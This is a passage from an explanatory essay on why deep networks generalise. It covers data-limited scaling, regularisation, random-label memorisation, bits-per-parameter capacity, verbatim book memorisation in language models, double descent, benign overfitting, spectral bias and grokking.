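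An honest score doesn't make the data sufficient, either. In the three-word example, someone with ten draws has a rough idea of the probabilities however fairly we score the forecast. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to many single-pass runs, shows the cost. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the population loss is roughly

$$R(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

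where $E$ is the floor that no model can beat and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The last term is the price of limited data, and single-pass training pays it in full. Finzi and colleagues use an estimate of 0.37 for $\beta$, so halving the term takes about 6.5 times as many tokens. And since the fresh batches come from the same distribution as the rest of the training text, their loss shows nothing about how the model would do on a different one, or whether it has captured the process.

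### When the data must be reused

There may soon be too little new text to train models in a single pass. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for training grows fourfold each year. A developer with spare computing power and no new text has to train on the old text again.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to work out how to spend extra computation when data is limited. It recommended increasing both parameters and epochs, with epochs growing slightly faster. According to Kim and colleagues, its scaling law predicts that loss falls with every additional epoch, and the fit excluded most of the runs that overfitted.

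Kim and colleagues studied what happens when those runs are included. They trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. A model with 300 million parameters improved on held-out text at first, then got worse with more epochs. Larger models didn't solve the problem, as one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when the number of epochs was tuned for each size. The best held-out loss from this standard recipe was 3.75.

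Min trained models repeatedly on the same billion tokens and found that the outcome depends heavily on details that hardly matter in a single pass, such as batch size. Small batches give noisier gradients, which seems to make it harder for the model to fit individual examples. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, batches of 64 sequences did better than batches of 512. But batches of 16 eventually gave a lower training loss than batches of 64 and a higher loss on held-out text, so anyone choosing between those two sizes by training loss would have picked the worse one.

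The table follows the same model while Min improves the recipe. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a token.

| Recipe | Best held-out loss | Epoch at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 sequences | 3.124 | 8 |
| Batches of 64 sequences | 2.977 | 20 |
| Documents joined in a new order each epoch | 2.971 | 24 |
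| Weight decay on the embeddings | 2.951 | 32 |
| Same embeddings for input and output | 2.946 | 32 |

So there is no fixed number of times that a dataset can usefully be repeated. The best number quadrupled here even though the data and model size stayed the same. But training for more repetitions with small batches is slow. By Min's extrapolation, a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years of training to get near its best stopping point.

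Theory predicts the direction of these results better than their size. When Qiu and colleagues applied their bound to a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the penalty for complexity grew faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was lowest after about one epoch. Kim's and Min's models kept improving on held-out text for 8 epochs or more. The setups differ, but an engineer who stopped training when the bound was lowest would probably stop much too early.

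### How regularisation acts on the gap

*Regularisation* is any change to training intended to lower the population loss, even if it raises the training loss. The shape of the training loss near a minimum helps explain why early stopping and weight decay can work. The loss there is roughly a bowl, steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The data determine the minimum's position much less precisely along the flat directions than along the steep ones, so the minimum would move most along the flat directions if we drew another sample.

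Early stopping relies on gradient descent converging faster in some directions than in others. If the curvature in some direction is $h$ and the step size is $\alpha$, each step covers a fraction $\alpha h$ of the remaining distance to the minimum. With $\alpha = 0.1$, fifty steps cover 99.5% of the distance where $h = 1$, but only 5% where $h = 0.01$. Stopping there keeps nearly all of the fit in the high-curvature directions, which the data support well, and little of the rest. The proof by Zhou and colleagues for very wide networks uses early stopping. In the typical case described earlier, ordinary gradient descent runs for a number of steps proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and the guarantee applies to the network at that point, not to one trained to the minimum.

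*Weight decay* shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, to the training loss. The penalty moves the minimum to a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of its old distance from zero in each direction, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the fraction is 91% in the steep direction and 9% in the flat one. The effect is much like that of early stopping, but it lasts however long training runs.

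Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, more than 30 times the customary 0.1. With this tuning, larger models again did better, and extrapolating the fitted trend to infinite model size gave a loss of 3.43. Such a large increase in weight decay is probably not needed in general. Min had five times as much data, and at the best batch size a weight decay of 0.3 was enough throughout, perhaps because the noise of small batches already provided some regularisation.

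*Augmentation* changes the data instead. An engineer who adds a mirror image of every dog photograph, with the same label, replaces the empirical distribution with one that is spread a little more widely. This helps because it adds a fact that the sample alone doesn't contain, that a dog's breed doesn't depend on which way it faces. Augmentation does harm when the transformation changes the correct label, as when turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Text has few safe transformations. Joining the documents in a new order each epoch, as Min did, is a mild one.

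A model can also generate extra training text. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on the original tokens mixed with text from an earlier model of the same size, and it outperformed the earlier model.

An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained separately. Suppose each of $K$ networks has a random error with variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

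$$\rho v+\frac{(1-\rho)\,v}{K}.$$

Adding members to the ensemble shrinks the second part, which comes from accidents of initialisation and data order, but not the first, which all members share because they trained on the same sample. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern: the ensemble's loss fell towards a limit roughly as $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of members. Three models of 300 million parameters together had a lower loss than the 3.43 projected for a single model of unlimited size. The best members for a large ensemble had trained for more epochs with less weight decay than the best single model. Each overfitted more on its own, but averaging their predictions offset this.

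Extrapolation suggests that an ensemble's loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of its models grew. The standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match that. The largest ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the loss the standard recipe would reach with 3.75 times as much data. These are large gains, but the experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, and extending the same factors to trillions is a guess based on the fitted curves.

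### Training on an estimate of the population loss

All these methods still use the training loss but limit how closely the network fits the training data. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) proposes minimising an estimate of the population loss directly, without held-out data.

Take a batch of $b$ examples and one parameter. Each example has its own gradient for that parameter, and ordinary training steps against their average. Suppose we compute the step from all but one of the examples and check whether it lowers the loss on the one left out. For a small step, the improvement is proportional to the left-out example's gradient times the average gradient of the others. Repeating this with each example left out in turn, and averaging, gives

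$$\mu^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the $b$ gradients and $\sigma^2$ their variance. Litman and Guo's rule is to update the parameter only if this quantity is positive.

For example, suppose that in a batch of five examples, the gradients for one parameter are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the gradients for another are 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both average 1, so ordinary gradient descent moves both parameters by the same amount. For the first parameter, the variance is 0 and the quantity is $1 - 0 = 1$, so it is updated. For the second, the variance is 4 and the quantity is $1 - 4/4 = 0$, so it is not. To a first approximation, changing the second parameter would have lowered the loss on only one example.

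The method is a small addition to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Litman and Guo tested it on small problems where ordinary training tends to memorise. A network trained on a quarter of the cases of division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on the rest after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for the usual optimiser. They also tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on a dataset of preferences between pairs of answers, after reversing 30% of the preferences. Its final accuracy was 64%, compared with 57% for the usual method.

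The theory behind the rule assumes that each batch is independent of everything the network has already trained on. Repeated epochs break that assumption, and they are where a better proxy would be most useful. The rule can evidently still help in that case, since the division experiment reused a small dataset many times, but we shouldn't expect the estimate to stay unbiased. Another problem would remain even with fresh data. A mislabelled photograph and the only picture of a rare breed in a batch can both produce a gradient that no other example shares, and the rule blocks the update in either case.

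## How can a network reach zero training loss by memorising?

A lookup table is the simplest learner that gets every training example right. It stores each training photograph with its label, then classifies a photograph by finding an exact match and returning its label. Its training error is zero as long as no photograph appears twice with different labels. Changing one pixel of a training image is enough to prevent a match, and without a match the table can only return a fixed answer, such as "cat". CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so that answer is wrong for 90% of new images.

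A network does arithmetic on pixel values and has no list of photographs to search. It can still do the job of such a list with fairly little arithmetic, because it only has to output the right number for each photograph, not store the photograph.

### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels at all on $n$ distinct inputs, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. Its units are *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which output zero for a negative number and leave a positive number unchanged. For an input $z$, the network computes

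$$c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max(a\cdot z-b_j,\;0).$$

The $d$ weights in $a$ reduce each input to a single number, its position on a line. Almost any choice of $a$, even a random one, gives distinct inputs distinct positions. We sort the inputs by position and place one threshold just before each, so that $b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_n<t_n$. A unit outputs zero for every input before its threshold, so the input at $t_1$ activates only the first unit, the input at $t_2$ activates the first two, and so on. We can therefore choose $w_1$ to fit the label at $t_1$, then $w_2$ to fit the label at $t_2$ without changing the output at $t_1$, and continue through $t_n$.

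Take the points $(1,1)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,5)$, with labels 1, 0 and 1. If $a=(1,1)$, their positions are 2, 4 and 6, and we can put the thresholds at 1, 3 and 5. The output weights must then satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} w_1 &= 1\\ 3w_1+w_2 &= 0\\ 5w_1+3w_2+w_3 &= 1. \end{aligned}$$

Solving the equations from top to bottom gives $w_1=1$, $w_2=-3$ and $w_3=5$. If the last label were 0 instead, only $w_3$ would change, to 4. The triangular shape guarantees a solution for any three labels, because each new equation adds one new weight with a positive coefficient.

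Away from the three points, the output depends on where we happened to put the line and the thresholds. The network outputs 2 at position 3, halfway between a point labelled 1 and a point labelled 0. It outputs −2 at position 5 and 13 at position 10. It outputs 0 for the point $(5,-1)$ only because that point shares position 4 with $(3,1)$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so 103,072 parameters would be enough to fit any labels on the 50,000 training images, provided no two images are identical. The network whose settings we counted earlier has 1,649,402 parameters, sixteen times as many. But the construction needs very precise parameters. With 50,000 positions on one line, some of the gaps are tiny, and the output weights must be huge to make the function jump from one label to another within those gaps.

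### Training on random labels

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent would find any. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would by replacing every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They kept the pictures, networks and training settings the same. No rule connects random labels to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by memorising them.

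Training took only a small constant factor longer than with real labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without weight decay, augmentation or other explicit regularisation.

| Network and dataset | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
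| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The small Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters. Inception and AlexNet are *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, while a fully connected network gives every pixel its own weights. With real labels, all three networks reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, but their test accuracies range from 52% to 86%. Random cropping, a form of augmentation, raises Inception's test accuracy to about 89%.

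The ImageNet result is perhaps the most striking, because the network had to learn more than 1.2 million random labels from 1,000 categories, and nobody had tuned its settings for the task. Networks could also fit images made of random noise. They began to fit these sooner than they fitted real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of dogs. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the regularity that remained and memorised the rest.

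These results show that a network's size, architecture, optimiser and settings can't by themselves explain why it does well on new data. The two training runs differ only in the labels, so an explanation based on those factors alone would predict the same generalisation gap for both. But Inception's gap is 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of everything the network can compute both fail for this reason. So does *uniform stability*, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case, whatever the labels are.

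Explicit regularisation can't be the main explanation either, because Inception reaches 86% accuracy on new images without any. It does help. On ImageNet, data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) together raised test accuracy from 60% to 78%. But it doesn't reliably prevent memorising. Inception still fitted every random label on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, although AlexNet failed to converge in the same test.

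The classical bounds still hold, even where they are vacuous. So do bounds that depend on the particular function that training found, such as the compression bound described earlier. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories carry about 166,000 bits, and almost no such set can be described in appreciably fewer. A network that reproduces the labels therefore can't be compressed to a much smaller file, and with a file of that size the bound is at least 1.07. The bound should be vacuous here, since the network is wrong on 90% of new images. With real labels, a much shorter file may be possible, and then the bound can be informative.

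The experiments show that a network trained on real labels could have memorised them, but not that it did. Why it usually ends up with something better is a separate question. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a later republication of the paper, describes this using *effective capacity*, informally the size of the set of functions that the training procedure can reach. That set includes functions that memorise the whole dataset. The republication also concludes that whatever makes these networks easy to optimise can't be what makes them generalise, because they were nearly as easy to optimise when there was nothing general to learn.

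### Zero error and zero loss

All the figures above are for accuracy, and zero error is easier to reach than zero cross-entropy. A prediction counts as correct if the true label gets the highest probability, but the loss is zero only if that probability is exactly 1, which a softmax never outputs.

Still, once a network gets every training example right, larger weights can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. Suppose there are two labels, and the right one always scores 1 point higher than the wrong one. The loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.313. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises the difference to 10 points and lowers the loss to 0.00005, without changing any answers.

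Memorising can bring the training loss to zero only if each input always has the same label, which isn't true of text. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "reviewer". Suppose the phrase occurs four times in the dataset, twice before "doctor" and once before each of the others. Any model that sees only this phrase must get at least two of the four wrong, and its average loss on them can't fall below 1.04 nats, the entropy of those frequencies. The minimum loss for the whole dataset is the average of such entropies, weighted by how often each context occurs. A model that has memorised the dataset perfectly approaches this minimum rather than zero, although the minimum is very low when nearly all contexts are long and unique.

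For a linear model, the paper gives two conditions under which the training loss can get arbitrarily close to the floor. First, some setting of the weights must reproduce the ratios between the observed frequencies of the tokens that followed each context. Second, the weights must be able to grow in a direction that keeps those ratios fixed while lowering the scores of all other tokens relative to the observed ones. Moving a distance $\gamma$ in that direction, in suitable units, reduces the probability of each token that never followed the context to at most $e^{-\gamma}$.

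### How many bits a network can hold

The random CIFAR-10 labels amounted to only about a tenth of a bit per parameter of the Inception network, so memorising them probably used far less than the network's full capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to find how much language models can memorise in *How much do language models memorize?*

They needed a definition that separates memorising a text from being able to predict it anyway. A model that can do arithmetic may give all 31 digits of $2^{100}$ without ever having met them. Their definition uses compression. A model that gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$ makes it possible to encode the text in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. The *unintended memorisation* of $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what a reference model already saves:

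$$\text{mem}_U(x)=\log_2\frac{\max(p_{\text{trained}}(x),\;p_{\text{ref}}(x))}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of $2^{-200}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-150}$, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model gives the passage a lower probability than the reference model does, it has memorised none of the passage. *Generalisation* is the rest of the information the trained model holds about the text.

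Morris and colleagues describe generalisation as information about the true data-generating process. For real text, however, they measure it against a model trained on much more text, which approximates the population distribution. A trained model could therefore score well on this measure without representing the process that produced the text.

One experiment measured capacity by training models on random strings, which ruled out generalisation. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The models used the GPT-2 architecture, had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and were trained on increasingly large sets of strings. The total number of memorised bits grew with the dataset at first, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about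 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may have missed parameter settings that would memorise more.

If the same rate holds for much larger models, 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by their estimate take up around 7 terabytes. The model could hold about one part in 2,000 of that, or 0.002 bits per training token. (Seven terabytes is less than half a byte per token, which would suit compressed text. The plain text would be several times larger.) Such a model therefore could not store its whole training set as a lookup table, however long it trained.

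Other experiments give quite different capacities. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method and found 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had only roughly 5,000 to 20,000 parameters and had to learn one random label for each four-token input, so only the labels counted as stored information. Song and Ye also trained the models with dropout and a strong weight decay of 1.0, both of which tend to hinder memorising. They treat the figure as what their models achieved, not as an upper limit.

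How much a network can memorise also depends on how long it trains. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. In their own experiments, they trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object", with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. They searched widely for good training settings and looked for the smallest model that could recall every fact. On their larger datasets, that model stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

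That figure counts all parameters, including the embedding table. The smallest model that learned 49,920 facts had only 4,617 parameters outside that table. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so counting only those parameters would give about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the table, which made up 99% of the model.

Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that the number of parameters a transformer needs to memorise $N$ facts grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million facts with random yes-or-no answers, that suggests something like a thousand parameters. But the answers contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about a thousand bits. Like the $2n+d$ construction, such proofs keep the parameter count low by allowing each parameter to be extremely precise, but an actual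 network stores each one in 16 or 32 bits.

### Text that language models store word for word

Even if a network's average capacity per token is small, it has plenty of room to store a few texts in full. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so at one byte per character, 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 13,000 books of that length.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that storage is very uneven. They studied 14 models whose parameters are public and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They measured the probability that a model, given a passage from a book, would continue with exactly the book's next 50 tokens, and counted those tokens as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model has to give each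 of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. With the threshold raised to 1%, memorised passages covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel in the same collection. Cooper and colleagues also got the model to reproduce the whole Harry Potter book almost word for word.

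Models can also memorise very different amounts of the same book. At the 1% threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 25% for Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, although both had trained on Books3. Larger models usually memorised more, but at the 50% threshold Pythia 12B had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B had.

To test whether a model could produce such passages without having stored them, Cooper and colleagues used books published after the Llama models' training data ended. In one such novel, every continuation apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability at least a trillion times below their threshold. So chance is not a credible explanation when a model reproduces long, distinctive passages.

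A model that reproduces predictable text has not necessarily memorised it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions from its training data almost verbatim, but a reference model, used to show what a model might write anyway, did so for 1.2%. Much code is so routine that a good programmer would often write the same lines. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that models trained on enough ordinary text, with all duplicates removed, reproduced training passages hardly more often than passages outside the training data.

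Duplicates probably explain much of the difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, since people quote and copy famous books all over the internet. A passage that occurs a hundred times has a hundred times as much weight in the empirical distribution as one that occurs once, so memorising it lowers the training loss by a hundred times as much. *Hubble* (2025) tested the effect of repetition by inserting chosen texts into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The models memorised a text better when it occurred more often relative to the size of the training data, so a password that occurred once was memorised better in a small collection than in a large one. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training, as later batches changed the parameters that had stored it.

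## Why do networks that could memorise often generalise instead?

A perfect fit fixes a function's values only at the training inputs, as the three-point network showed. When many functions fit the data exactly, something other than the loss must determine which one training returns, and the network's performance on new inputs depends on the result. In a very small model, we can trace how training arrives at one function from start to finish.

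### One observation and two weights

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has a single training example, $x=(1,2)$ with $y=5$. Every pair of weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ has zero loss, but different pairs give different predictions for nearly every other input. The norm in the table is the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$.

| Weights | Norm | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (2, 1) |
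|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5 | 10 |
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |
| (−1, 3) | 3.16 | 5 | 1 |

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times $(1,2)$, so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along that direction. Starting from $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to $(0.5,1)$, then $(0.75,1.5)$, and the error halves with each step as they approach $(1,2)$. The line of solutions is perpendicular to this path, so $(1,2)$ is the solution nearest the starting point. Because training started at zero, it is also the solution with the smallest norm.

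The preference for small weights comes from the algorithm and its starting point, not from the loss. Researchers call it an *implicit bias*. Starting from weights $(4,0)$, gradient descent would end at $(4.2,0.4)$, which fits the example just as well but outputs 8.8 for the input $(2,1)$ instead of 4.

The argument extends to any linear model with more weights than examples. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so a run that starts with all weights at zero and reaches zero loss ends at the least-norm solution. Zhang and colleagues computed such a solution directly for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They replaced the plain product with a *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The solution fitted every training label and was wrong on only 1.2% of the test digits. Adding regularisation didn't improve the result.

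This result doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, because their outputs aren't linear in their weights. The linear case is still a useful guide, and it explains one of the stranger facts about large models.

### Why the worst fit is in the middle

If we fit a weighted sum of fixed, randomly chosen functions to ten points scattered along a smooth curve, the result depends on the number of weights. With 4 weights, the model follows the points roughly but can't pass through all ten. With 10, it passes through every point but swings to extreme values elsewhere. With 10,000, it passes through every point and runs smoothly between them.

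Test error therefore falls at first as the model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent* in 2019.

At the peak, with ten weights and ten points, there is normally exactly one perfect fit, however extreme its weights. Similarly, with one weight and the single observation $x=0.1$, $y=5$, the only perfect fit is $w=50$, which gives an output of 100 for a new input of 2. If a second feature equals 1 for both inputs, many perfect fits exist. The one with the least norm is $(0.495,4.95)$, and it gives an output of 5.9 for the new input. An extra feature can never raise the least norm, because the old weights, with a zero for the new feature, still fit the data.

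In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object to how such plots measure complexity. They re-examined the 2019 experiments that did not use deep networks. One used a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups and predicts the average label of each group. The horizontal axis first showed the number of groups in a single tree. Once that tree could grow no further, the experimenters added more trees and averaged their predictions. The second descent began exactly at this switch. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

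The linear case has a similar but less visible switch. Curth and colleagues prove that a least-norm fit with 10,000 features and ten examples is equivalent to first compressing the features to ten combinations without using the labels, then fitting ten weights. So the number of fitted weights stops growing at ten, and adding more features only improves the combinations.

Curth and colleagues propose counting *effective* parameters instead. In all the models they studied, a prediction is a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a coefficient. To get the count, they add up the squared coefficients, average that total over the inputs of interest, and multiply by the number of training examples $n$. A model that averages the $k$ nearest examples has $n/k$ effective parameters. In the one-observation case, the model with one weight multiplies the training label by 20 to get its output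 of 100, so it has 400 effective parameters on that input. The model with two weights multiplies the label by 1.19, so it has about 1.4. When they plotted test error against this count, the double descent curve became the U-shaped curve of the classical textbooks.

This is a convincing argument against using the number of parameters to measure complexity. It doesn't change the practical finding that adding parameters can lower the population loss, and it doesn't cover deep networks.

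### When fitting noise does little harm

The ten-point example had no errors in its labels. A dataset like ImageNet has many, and a network with zero training error has fitted those too. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a least-norm linear model can fit such errors with almost no harm to its predictions.

Suppose the inputs of 1,000 examples vary strongly in ten directions, with variance 1 in each, and faintly in 100,000 others, with variance 0.0001 in each. The true labels depend only on the ten strong directions, but the recorded labels include random noise. The faint part of an input has a squared length of about 10, and the faint parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular. To fit an error of 1 in one label, the model can add that example's faint part, divided by 10, to its weights. This changes the output by 1 for that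 example, but typically by only about 0.003 for any other input. A thousand such corrections, with random signs, change the output for a new input by about 0.1, which adds a squared error of about 1% of the noise variance.

In general, with $k$ strong directions and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the noise raises the population loss by roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right),\qquad R=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\dots},$$

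where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $i$, from largest to smallest. $R$ is an effective number of faint directions, equal to the actual number when they all have the same variance. Here the two terms are 0.01 each. With only 2,000 faint directions, the second would be 0.5, and the model would pass on about half the noise. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the formula is right up to constant factors. They also need the total variance, relative to the largest, to be small compared with $n$, or the model may lose too much of the signal. In the example it is 20, against 1,000 examples.

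So interpolation is harmless only if there are many more directions than examples and most of them hardly matter for prediction. If there are infinitely many directions and their variances stay fixed as the data grow, very few patterns of variance work. Variances that fall as $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ work, but variances that fall as $1/k^{1.1}$ don't. Far more patterns work if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the dataset.

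"Harmless" refers to the population loss, and the training loss is still a very poor estimate of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of examples because the labels are noisy, a network with no training errors has a generalisation gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it is trained on. Image classifiers are only partly protected from noise, since their test error rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues randomised more of the labels.

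### Smooth functions first

A neural network's implicit bias also affects the order in which it learns. Networks tend to learn slowly varying components of a function before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called *spectral bias*. In the experiments of *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained on a sum of sine waves fitted the lowest-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times their amplitude.

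This matters for generalisation because fast and slow waves can agree at every training point. The functions $\sin(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(10\pi x)$ have the same values at $x=0$, ¼, ½ and ¾, but at $x=$ ⅛ the first is 0.71 and the second is −0.71. Training examples at those four points can't distinguish the two functions, but a network that learns slow waves much faster will fit the examples with something close to the first, leaving no error to push it towards the second. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) describes how a network fills in regions without training data with a low-frequency function.

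These networks learn low frequencies first because gradient descent converges quickly in the directions where those frequencies lie, which is related to the reason early stopping works. This bias helps only if the target is smooth. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) treats the bias as an obstacle to solving differential equations, whose solutions often combine a wide range of frequencies.

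For photographs, the evidence is mixed. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in modern image classifiers. But on CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class. A good classifier presumably has to change its answer sharply somewhere between a cat and a dog, so it should not be as smooth as possible everywhere.

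### Grokking

In most of these cases, a network starts to do well on new data while it is still learning the training data. In *grokking*, by contrast, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is nearly perfect. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in small transformers trained on tasks such as division modulo a prime number. (Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.) The network trains on some of the possible equations and is tested on the rest. It apparently memorises the training equations first, and starts getting the others right much later.

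Song and Ye review an earlier explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which two mechanisms compete inside the network. One memorises and forms quickly, while the other computes the answer and forms more slowly. The second produces the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Nanda and colleagues traced the computing mechanism in networks trained on modular addition and found that it formed before test accuracy improved, so the jump in accuracy comes at the end of a more gradual change.

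Song and Ye found a way to measure the race between memorisation and generalisation. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all the division equations for a given prime. The *generalisation time* is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. To measure the *memorisation time* separately, they replaced the answers with the same amount of random information, which a model can only memorise, and counted the epochs until the model reached 99% accuracy on it.

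Larger models memorised much faster. Memorisation speed depended on the fraction of a model's estimated capacity that the data would fill. According to Song and Ye's fitted curve, memorising takes roughly 1,000 epochs when the data would fill 40% of the capacity, but under 40 epochs when they would fill 10%. Generalisation time also fell with size, but less steeply. Small models therefore generalised before they could memorise and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store all the answers. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, which is called grokking.

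Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. But the crossing point was too high as a prediction, since consistent grokking, meaning a delay in all ten repetitions, began at sizes about 32% below it.

The fitted curves also predicted that above a prime of about 168, memorising should never win consistently at any model size, because a larger prime means more equations, which take longer to memorise. Song and Ye found five exceptions at primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction was fairly good, given that the curves were fitted only to primes from 97 to 139.

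The race is a better explanation of when a delay appears than of why the model eventually generalises. A model keeps memorising while Song and Ye measure its generalisation time, so the two times aren't fully separate, and the offset changes with the training settings. It is also unclear how to define a generalisation time for ordinary text, which has no single rule to discover.

### Does simplicity explain it?

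Small norms, smooth curves and compact rules all suggest that networks generalise because training finds a simple function among the many that fit the data. Belkin has called this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Others, including Andrew Gordon Wilson, make this idea precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

A counting argument supports this idea. Fewer than $2^{21}$ functions have a description of at most 20 bits. If 50 yes-or-no labels were coin tosses, the chance that any of these functions matched them all would be less than $2^{21}/2^{50}$, or about one in 500 million. So if such a short function does fit the labels, luck is not a credible explanation. A huge network with a bias towards short functions can represent almost any function, but it learns a complicated one only if nothing simpler fits. This would also explain the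 random-label experiments, where the same network and training settings can generalise from real labels but memorise random ones, because only the real labels have a short function that fits them.

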